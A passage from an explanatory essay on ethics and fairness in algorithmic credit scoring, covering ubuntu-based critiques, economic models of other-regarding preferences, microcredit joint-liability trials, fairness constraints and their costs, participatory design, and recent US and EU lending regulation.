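In *Against Relationality*, St Johns makes a similar point against Birhane, arguing that only statistics can show, for example, that Black women in America have the highest rate of pregnancy complications. This is partly unfair, since Birhane cites statistical studies of bias and admits that the line between rational and relational approaches is blurred. But lived experience has limits as a starting point. A Black patient who was passed over because of the commercial health score could not have known that white patients with the same score were healthier. St Johns also points out that "lived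 experience" is a term from German philosophy that conservatives have used as readily as progressives, so relying on it does not guarantee the conclusions Birhane wants.

### What the argument is aimed at

Mhlambi's argument could be a criticism of how designers describe people, the moral standard they use, or the goal they give a system, and it works better against some of these than others.

The criticism that these systems misdescribe people does not apply to most credit scores. A profit-maximising score does not depend on any view of personhood, since it works equally well whether borrowers repay out of calculation or out of duty to their families. But some designs wrongly assume that people are separate individuals, such as the Nairobi start-up's fraud check, which treats a shared phone as suspicious. Taking relationships into account would improve that check, but it would not lead the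 company to treat applicants more kindly. A lender could also score applicants by whether their friends repay, and use the result to reject more of them.

The moral criticism is harder to assess. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm gives fewer loans to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but members of the minority do worse on these measures because of discrimination at school, at work and in housing. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, and others would call it biased because it adds to an existing injustice. Ubuntu gives a reason to call it biased, but so do many egalitarian theories with no account of personhood.

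The history also does not show that rationality is the wrong standard. Mhlambi says that Africans and indigenous people were rational all along. If so, the colonisers applied their own standard falsely, and one could respond by applying it honestly. A better reason to reject the standard is that some people, such as infants, reason very little and still matter.

The argument is strongest as an objection to the goal. The lender in the earlier examples gives borrowers' welfare zero weight, and the demand to put people before profit directly opposes that. But the zero weight comes from the company's objective, so its managers could sincerely believe in ubuntu and still have to answer to shareholders who want the highest return. This may be why Mhlambi's proposals include changes to funding.

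### Does ubuntu change a decision?

Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), republished by the University of Cape Town, finds that writers on ubuntu and AI often describe a problem such as bias, then introduce ubuntu as a philosophy of care and solidarity without showing how it would lead to a different decision. Nyamnjoh (2025), a researcher at the same university's EthicsLab, also warns of tokenism, but he wants to keep ubuntu and use it to challenge inequalities of power.

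The clearest of the article's exceptions concerns consent. Under the usual approach, a person's own consent is enough for her data to be shared. But a loan applicant who lets an app read her contacts also reveals something about her friends, and her records help the lender judge strangers who resemble her. If data are relational in this way, one person's permission is not enough, and some authors propose that communities govern data together. That would change what a lending app may collect, but it would not determine whom the app should approve.

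It is also unclear how much of this is unique to ubuntu. Gädeke, who compares ubuntu with republican political thought, asks what relational theories have in common if African, feminist, Chinese and possibly Marxist and Christian approaches all count. In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) grant that communitarian ethics is not only African and that ubuntu resembles the golden rule. They still see practical and symbolic value in using it, because Africans have had little say in international guidelines on AI. That is a good argument for including Africans in writing the guidelines, even if the guidelines come out much the same.

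Critics also worry that a community may mistreat its members. St Johns associates ubuntu and other African frameworks with patriarchy and social hierarchy. The Cape Town article reports a more sympathetic criticism from Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who use African feminism to rework ubuntu so that it accounts for power between men and women. In lending, for example, if people earn personhood by serving the community, a loan committee might refuse a woman because she has left her husband, and call it a judgement of her standing. American credit managers made similar judgements and called them assessments of "character".

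One reply redefines autonomy instead of giving it up. In the account that Gwagwa and colleagues favour, a community helps a person use her own abilities and knowledge to choose freely how to live. Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, also draws on ubuntu and Western moral philosophy for a relational idea of autonomy. Relational autonomy protects the woman before the committee only if she can reject the community's help, so it still requires some individual rights.

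### Other ways to count other people

Economists have their own models of people who care about others. In one that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a person who receives *x* while somebody else receives a larger amount *y* has utility

*x* − *α*(*y* − *x*),

where *α* measures how much she dislikes being behind. (A similar term covers her discomfort at being ahead.) If *α* is 0.5 and someone offers her 20 out of 100, accepting is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, so she refuses and takes nothing. This fits the refusals in the bargaining experiments described earlier.

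Such a model changes a lender's forecast of what borrowers will do, but not the lender's goal. Suppose a borrower could gain 100 by defaulting on a loan that her cousin has guaranteed, at a cost to the cousin of 400. If she counts the cousin's losses at more than a quarter of her own, she will repay. A lender that knows this can approve her without collateral while still giving no weight to either cousin's welfare. It may even exploit this kind of concern by demanding guarantors from everyone.

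In his *capability approach*, Amartya Sen judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, because the same resources do more for some people than for others. Two applicants may have equal incomes and equal risks of default, but one lives beside a bus route and the other cannot reach any job without a car. A profit-maximising lender treats them alike. A lender following Sen would accept a higher risk for the second applicant, and would check a year later both whether borrowers had paid and whether they could get to work. Some philosophers add that capabilities are partly abilities to relate to other people, which brings the approach close to ubuntu. Capabilities are hard to measure because records show what people did, not what they could have done. Somebody also has to decide which abilities matter most.

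A third option is a *social welfare function*, a formula for combining everyone's well-being into one number, that gives priority to the worst-off. One simple version adds up the square roots of people's well-being, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Such a rule can still set a stricter limit on lending to the poor. Suppose again that a borrower gains 200 from repaying and loses 1,000 from defaulting. For a poor applicant whose well-being starts at 1,100, repaying raises the square root from 33.2 to 36.1, while defaulting lowers it to 10. The loan does good on average only if the risk of default is below about 11.1 percent. For a comfortable applicant who starts at 10,000, the limit is about 16.2 percent. The limit is lower for the poor applicant because a default would leave him with almost nothing.

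Philosophers disagree about whether to apply the priority to final outcomes, as here, or to people's prospects. If the formula takes the square root of each applicant's *expected* well-being, both applicants have the same limit of 16.7 percent, and expected gains below that limit count for more when they go to the poor applicant. So even a lender committed to helping the worst-off has to choose between protecting poor people from a bad result and giving them a better chance.

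### Saving in a circle

Lending that relies on relationships is much older than these theories. In a rotating savings group, ten members might each pay in $50 a month, and every month a different member takes the $500. Someone saving alone at that rate would wait ten months, while the members wait five and a half months on average and never more than ten.

The first member to collect has in effect borrowed $450 without interest, and she could stop paying. Siwan Anderson, Jean-Marie Baland and Karl Ove Moene (2009) show in *Enforcement in Informal Saving Groups* that the threat of expulsion cannot keep her paying if she is selfish and always collects first, because she can save the same $50 a month by herself and have another $500 by the time the next round would have paid her. The groups therefore need some social penalty to survive. The evidence comes from a Nairobi slum, where groups also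 use rules to discourage members from leaving.

Members may still join for their own benefit rather than for the sake of the community. In earlier work on roughly the same groups, Anderson and Baland found that most members were women, particularly women who lived with a partner and had their own income. They suggest that wives join to protect their savings from husbands who would spend the money immediately.

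### Trials of joint liability

Microcredit lenders, which make small loans to poor people without collateral, adopted the idea of organising borrowers into groups. Under *joint liability*, if one member fails to repay, the others must cover the debt or lose access to further loans.

Self-interest is enough to explain why joint liability might work. Suppose two neighbours, Amina and Grace, each owe $110, and future loans are worth $300 to Grace. If Amina defaults, Grace will pay the whole $220 to keep borrowing, so she has a selfish reason to make sure that Amina's business is sound. But if future loans are worth only $200 to Grace, she will default too, although she would have repaid her own $110 if she weren't also liable for Amina's debt.

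The economist Maitreesh Ghatak showed in 1999 that selfish borrowers would also sort themselves usefully. Suppose each borrower whose business succeeds must pay $50 if her partner's fails. When she succeeds, having a partner with a 10 percent chance of failing instead of a 40 percent chance saves her $15 on average. A safe borrower succeeds 90 percent of the time, so the safer partner is worth $13.50 to her, compared with $9 to a risky borrower who succeeds 60 percent of the time. Safe borrowers will therefore pair up, and the lender can offer them better terms without knowing who they are.

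In practice, joint liability seems to matter less than these models suggest. Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan (2014), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, ran two randomised trials with a bank in the Philippines. In one, the bank removed joint liability from half of its existing groups, which still met every week. Three years later, default had not risen and the converted groups were larger, which suggests that liability for others had been keeping some people away. In the other trial, the bank assigned new villages to one type of loan or the other. Default again did not differ after two years, but the bank set up fewer groups under individual liability.

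A trial in Mongolia by Orazio Attanasio, Britta Augsburg and colleagues (2015) offered women joint loans in 15 villages and individual loans in another 15, with 10 more villages for comparison. Repayment was similar under both, but only the joint loans led to more businesses run by women and more spending on food, perhaps because group members discouraged each other from using the money for other things. Fenella Carpena, Shawn Cole and colleagues (2013) found a modest effect on repayment when an Indian lender switched from individual to joint liability, with the same borrower becoming 6 percent less likely to miss a monthly instalment. The timing of the switch was not random, so this is weaker evidence than the trials.

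Members of a loan group can put severe pressure on one another. The anthropologist Lamia Karim described in 2008 how members of such groups in Bangladesh seized defaulters' belongings, and sometimes parts of their houses, to recover the debts. A lender that looked only at its repayment records would have counted those loans as successes.

Meetings may do some good without any shared debt. In Kolkata, Benjamin Feigenberg, Erica Field and Rohini Pande (2013) randomly assigned first-time borrowers, each liable only for her own loan, to groups that met either weekly or monthly. Those who had met weekly were still seeing more of each other almost two years later and were more willing to share risks. They were also about a third as likely to default on their next loan, although by then all the groups met equally often. Self-interest could also explain this, since a borrower has reason to stay on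 good terms with a friend who may lend her money. But the women became more likely to repay because of relationships that began at the lender's meetings, which a score based on each applicant's past could not have predicted.

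## How can built-in assumptions be changed, and who decides?

A lender acting on any of these ideas would usually have to start from a model it already runs. The lender in the earlier example uses a 10 percent cut-off, gains 100 from a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default. To revise its model, its managers would need to write down what the model assumes, test it, choose among alternatives, give applicants a way to object, and check the results later. Researchers have proposed tools for all of these steps, but there is much less evidence on whether the tools change what organisations do.

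### Writing the assumptions down

*Value-sensitive design*, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, begins with a list of everyone a system affects, including people who never use it. For a car loan, the list might include the borrower's children and the cousin who guarantees the debt. Designers ask these people what matters to them, then study how each technical choice helps or hinders it. The lender might learn that borrowers fear losing the car more than paying a high interest rate, and might then consider predicting repossession instead of late payment. Much of the evidence for the method comes from case studies by its supporters, so it is hard to know what the designers would have done without it.

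Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, discuss the objection that such methods expect designers to identify a value before applying it. In practice, people often work out what fairness requires while designing. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, takes a similar point from Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and that they discover what they value by choosing between particular policies.

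This suggests a practical way to question the lender's managers. They may not know what welfare weight borrowers deserve, but still have a firm view on whether to approve 50 more people with a 12 percent risk of default. On the earlier figures, the lender would expect to lose 1,000 on these loans and the borrowers would expect to gain 2,800 in total. Managers who would approve these loans are giving borrowers at least 0.36 of the weight they give the company.

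Fish and Stark propose *reflexive design*, in which designers keep examining their own choices throughout a project. They name four aims: value fidelity, appropriate accuracy, value legibility and value contestation. For a lender, these roughly mean checking that its measure of fairness matches what people mean by the word, its model is accurate enough about the right things, and outsiders can see and dispute the values it applies. Their argument is conceptual and leaves open whether a company under pressure to make money would decide anything differently.

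The managers can record their answers in a *model card*, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, its limits and its performance for different groups. A *datasheet* does the same for the data. The lender's documents could include its guess about how rejected applicants would have behaved, and the figures of 100 and 900 behind its cut-off. In a small experiment by Karen Boyd (2021), engineers working with a problematic dataset raised ethical issues earlier and more often if they also received a datasheet. Raising an issue does not necessarily change a decision, though, and many documents omit the awkward parts. Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on the Hugging Face platform and found that developers filled in the training section much more often than the limitations section.

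### Fairness tests that backfire

Suppose the managers now want to make the model fair. They could remove race from its inputs, or require it to have the same approval rate or the same error rate for each group. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that each of these popular constraints can harm the people it is meant to help.

Their main example is screening for diabetes. They trained models on survey data from 18,000 American adults and assumed, based on earlier research, that screening benefits a typical patient whose risk is above 1.5 percent. A model that ignores race underestimates the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for white patients. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, it estimates the risk at about 1.15 percent, although the actual rate among such patients is close to 2 percent.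 As a result, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of white patients would be tested even though they could not expect to benefit.

Equal screening rates cause similar errors. With accurate predictions and a single risk threshold, doctors would screen 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of white patients. If they instead screened the riskiest 85 percent of each group, the threshold would be about 2.5 percent for Asian patients and 1 percent for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss useful tests, while some white patients would be tested needlessly. Doctors could also equalise the share of people with diabetes who go unscreened, which under the single threshold is 1.7 percent for white patients and less than 0.1 percent for Asian patients. To bring both to 0.7 percent, they would need thresholds of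 0.9 percent for white patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients, which would cause much the same harm.

The argument is persuasive for diabetes because 1.5 percent is roughly the right threshold for the patients, but the lender's 10 percent cut-off is right only for the lender. In the earlier example, borrowers with a risk of up to 16.7 percent could expect to gain from a loan. If a fairness rule led the lender to accept applicants from one group with a risk of up to 14 percent, the lender would lose money on the extra loans, but those applicants would benefit on average. The rule would hurt people if the lender complied by tightening the cut-off for everyone else or by lending to applicants with a 20 percent risk.

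Limited budgets make the choice harder. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider a programme that pays for rides to court, so that fewer people go to jail for missing a hearing. In Boston, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Maximising attendance would mean spending more of the money on white defendants, while helping equal shares of Black and white defendants would prevent fewer missed hearings, and accurate prediction does not settle which is better.

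### What a constraint costs the lender

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro estimated what fairness rules would cost a lender. They used the same American credit scores from 2003 that Liu and colleagues later used. They assumed a loan was profitable if the borrower's risk of default was below 18 percent.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
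|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each racial group | 100% |
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Approve the same share of reliable borrowers in each group | 92.8% |
| Also approve the same share of eventual defaulters | 80.2% |
| Approve the same share of all applicants | 69.8% |

A lender that could make at most $1 million would therefore give up $72,000 to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in each group, and $302,000 to approve the same share of all applicants in each group. The cost depends on how well the lender predicts who will repay. With perfect predictions, approving the same share of reliable borrowers would cost nothing. But this standard, like others that define fairness by merit, leaves in place whatever inequality made some people less reliable.

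A lender can adopt a constraint in part. Suppose its current model earns $1 million with a 12-point gap in approval rates between two groups. Model B would earn $990,000 with a 7-point gap, and model C would earn $980,000 with a 9-point gap. A lender that cares only about profit and the gap should not choose C, because B is better on both. But to choose between B and the current model, managers must decide whether narrowing the gap by five points is worth $10,000. Of the three models, these two form what economists call the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no other option beats on both counts.

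Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, work out this frontier, the best possible combinations of profit and fairness, for a lender that may use any rule, including one that depends on group membership. They prove that for a wide range of fairness measures, the best rules apply a separate cut-off for each group to applicants' predicted chances of repaying, whatever technique produced the predictions. An auditor who knows how risk is distributed in each group can therefore calculate the frontier and see how far a lender's model falls short of it.

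Some of these rules are hard to defend. Suppose approved men repay more often than approved women, and a fairness rule requires the two groups' repayment rates to match. The cheapest way to comply may be to refuse some of the men most likely to repay. Wilms and Heitz show that rules with such an upper limit on the predicted chance of repayment can appear on the frontier, so a rule can be the best available by the chosen measures and still seem absurd to an applicant it refuses.

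### Showing managers the trade-off

In *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, Lee and Floridi (2020) propose comparing the models a lender could use instead of applying pass-or-fail fairness tests. They took 100,000 American mortgage applications from 2011, half approved and half refused, and trained five algorithms to predict the decisions. They imagined a lender with $1 billion to lend and multiplied this sum by each model's accuracy. A model that was right 60 percent of the time would produce $600 million of good loans, or 4,000 typical loans of $150,000. They used this as a rough measure of access to credit and plotted it against the share of Black applicants each model would refuse.

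| Change of model | Good loans | Share of Black applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| From naive Bayes to random forest | +$55.3 million (368 loans) | −10.7 points |
| From logistic regression to a decision tree | +$15.6 million (103 loans) | +3.8 points |

Random forest, which combines many decision trees, beats naive Bayes on both measures. The choice between logistic regression and a single decision tree is harder, because the tree would provide about a hundred more loans but refuse more Black applicants. Managers using the chart have to state whether they care more about providing more loans or refusing fewer Black applicants.

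The specific numbers have little value because the data show whether lenders approved a loan but not whether the borrower repaid it. Lee and Floridi assume that every approved loan was repaid and every refused applicant would have defaulted. A model that perfectly copied a prejudiced lender would therefore get the highest possible score for access to credit. Lee and Floridi present the exercise as a demonstration of the method, not as evidence about discrimination.

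They also found that giving the models each applicant's race changed the results much less than switching algorithms did. Other features already revealed a good deal about race. For an otherwise typical applicant, the chance of being Black was 36 percent if the loan had FHA insurance and 19 percent if it did not. FHA insurance also predicted refusal, so a lender that removed it as a stand-in for race would lose a sign of risk.

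### The search for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can often find a model about as accurate as their current one but with a smaller gap between groups, because data rarely single out one best model, as with the three scorecards that gave every past customer the same score. An analyst might train several hundred versions with different features and settings, keep those whose accuracy is within an agreed margin of the best, and pick the one with the smallest gap. American lawyers call such a model a *less discriminatory alternative*.

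Efforts to change a model can stall when the parties disagree about how accurate the replacement must be. The online lender Upstart let an independent monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, examine its model after critics questioned its use of educational data. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones, and identified alternatives that reduced the gap. But the two sides disagreed about whether the alternatives were accurate enough, and the monitor's work ended in 2024 with the dispute unresolved.

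For decades, American lenders had a legal reason to look for less discriminatory policies. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and extended to race and other characteristics in 1976, bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, the Act's detailed rules, allowed for claims of *disparate impact*. A lender could break the law with a neutral-looking policy that harmed one group more than others, even unintentionally, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory policy could meet as well.

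In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for most of Regulation B, changed the regulation so that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination no longer covers unintended effects. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a lender to use any information that it does not use to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The agency reasoned that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but does not mention the consequences of a policy. It also worried that lenders would take race into account to protect themselves from lawsuits. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them against the change.

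The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The law firm says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question for this Act. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) reports the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

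The change affects some loans more than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders still have a reason to look for alternatives. The Federal Reserve Board, not the CFPB, writes the rules on credit discrimination for many car dealers.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal everywhere, which limits how a lender can close a gap between groups. Regulation B forbids using race in a credit score, so a lender cannot use the group-specific cut-offs on Wilms and Heitz's frontier. It also forbids neutral-looking criteria that a lender designs as stand-ins for race, whether to harm a group or to help it. A lender that chose features to approve more Black applicants could therefore face a legal challenge.

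### Giving people a vote

So far, only the lender's managers have chosen between models. In *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried a wider vote with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to charities. Its staff had to decide which charity got each donation, often weighing a short drive against greater need.

About two dozen people took part, drawn from the non-profit's staff, the charities, the volunteers and the food donors. Each saw pairs of imaginary charities that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation, and chose which should get the food. An algorithm learned a model of each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then decide whether that rule or the learned model represented them better.

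When a new donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the charities and gives each one points based on its rank. The participants also decided how to divide the voting power among the groups, on average giving 46 percent to the staff, 24 percent to the charities, 19 percent to the volunteers and 11 percent to the donors.

Suppose three charities are being ranked, and each gets two points for first place, one for second and none for third, multiplied by each group's weight. The staff's models rank them A, B, C, the charities' models B, A, C, and the models of the volunteers and donors C, B, A. A gets 2 × 46 + 24 = 116 points, B gets 46 + 2 × 24 + 19 + 11 = 124, and C gets 2 × 19 + 2 × 11 = 60. B wins because no group ranked it last, even though the staff, who have the most weight, preferred A.

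When the researchers ran the finished rule on past donations, it would have sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making the average drive longer. Building the rule also showed the staff that some of their own decisions had been inconsistent. This is good evidence that ordinary participants can produce a workable rule, but a simulation can't show how staff would use it on a busy day.

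In 2023 the language-model developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's in a test covering nine social characteristics, and performed about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

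Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warn in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that companies can use consultation to make a system look legitimate while keeping control of it. In both these cases, the organisation decided what to ask and what to do with the answers. This did less harm at 412 Food Rescue because everyone involved wanted to get food to people who needed it. A car lender could let applicants vote on which borderline cases to approve, but as long as shareholders set the return on each loan, the applicants would only be deciding which of them got loans. To change the objective, borrowers would need a say over the money, as members of a savings group have.

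### Reasons and objections

However the lender chooses its new model, American law requires it to notify applicants it refuses, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state the main reasons or tell them how to obtain a statement of those reasons. The reasons must be specific, so telling an applicant that her score was too low is not enough. The CFPB left this duty in place when it changed Regulation B.

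A lender's reasons for its decision are useful to an applicant whose credit file is wrong. In a 2012 study for the Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help and disputed the mistakes they found. About one in five got a report corrected, and the corrections moved about one in twenty into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. But an applicant with an accurate file can't use this process to argue that being 90 days late is a poor definition of default, or that the lender should take her losses into account.

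In Europe, people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by computer, apart from certain exceptions with safeguards. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked the German credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted her information, and it argued that it made no decisions because it only sold scores to banks. The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank and the bureau could each have held the other responsible for the refusal.

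The Court went further in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company might, for example, explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides what she can see.

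Narayanan thinks the fight over fairness metrics has drawn attention away from protections like these. Companies have been more willing to fix statistical gaps than to offer proper appeals, partly because appeals need staff and automation was meant to reduce staffing. In the Netherlands, an automated system helped officials wrongly accuse people of welfare fraud, and those people had little chance to contest the accusations. The resulting scandal led the government to resign in 2021.

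### Reviewing the organisation

Some months after introducing the new model, the lender should check whether it is working, usually by testing whether people with each score still default at the expected rate. Regulation B requires lenders to repeat such checks if their scores use age. But these checks don't cover what happens to people after they default, so a model could pass every time while the lender's debt collectors were ruining them.

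Narayanan therefore argues for assessing the whole organisation that makes the decisions. He says that calling an algorithm fair or unfair by itself is a "category error", because we may learn little from its statistical properties about what happens to people. When courts in Kentucky began using risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, which an audit of the scores would have missed. It was not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been.

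A fairness audit can also hide that a system doesn't work. Sellers of hiring software advertise that their products have passed tests for bias, but Narayanan knows of no seller that has let independent researchers test whether its products predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could treat men and women equally and still be demeaning and pointless.

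The argument goes too far if it means that changing an algorithm achieves little. Changing the health score's target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in its highest-risk group, without any reform of the hospital. Narayanan grants that companies and governments have fixed some discriminatory algorithms under public pressure. Looking beyond the algorithm is most useful when it reveals options that a modeller would not consider. A lender with $100,000 to spend could buy better data or give borrowers who lose their jobs a few months without payments. It would have to compare the two to find out which would prevent more defaults.

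Narayanan thinks the public should decide, through democratic politics, how far a company must go to correct past injustice. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and journalists found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live where they could get it. No formula can settle how much of that gap Amazon was obliged to close. In Narayanan's view, researchers who want more redistribution have to persuade the public instead of building it into a definition of fairness. That is sensible advice for winning lasting change, but majorities can be content with unfair treatment of a minority, which is one reason to have laws against discrimination.

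The EU has gone furthest in regulating the organisation as well as the model. Its AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Before lenders start using such a system, they must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, and they must tell applicants that they use it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Narayanan considers the Act's approach comprehensive but leaves open whether companies will respond with more than "compliance theater". The credit-scoring category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a European lender that treated a shared phone as a sign of fraud might not have to assess that check.
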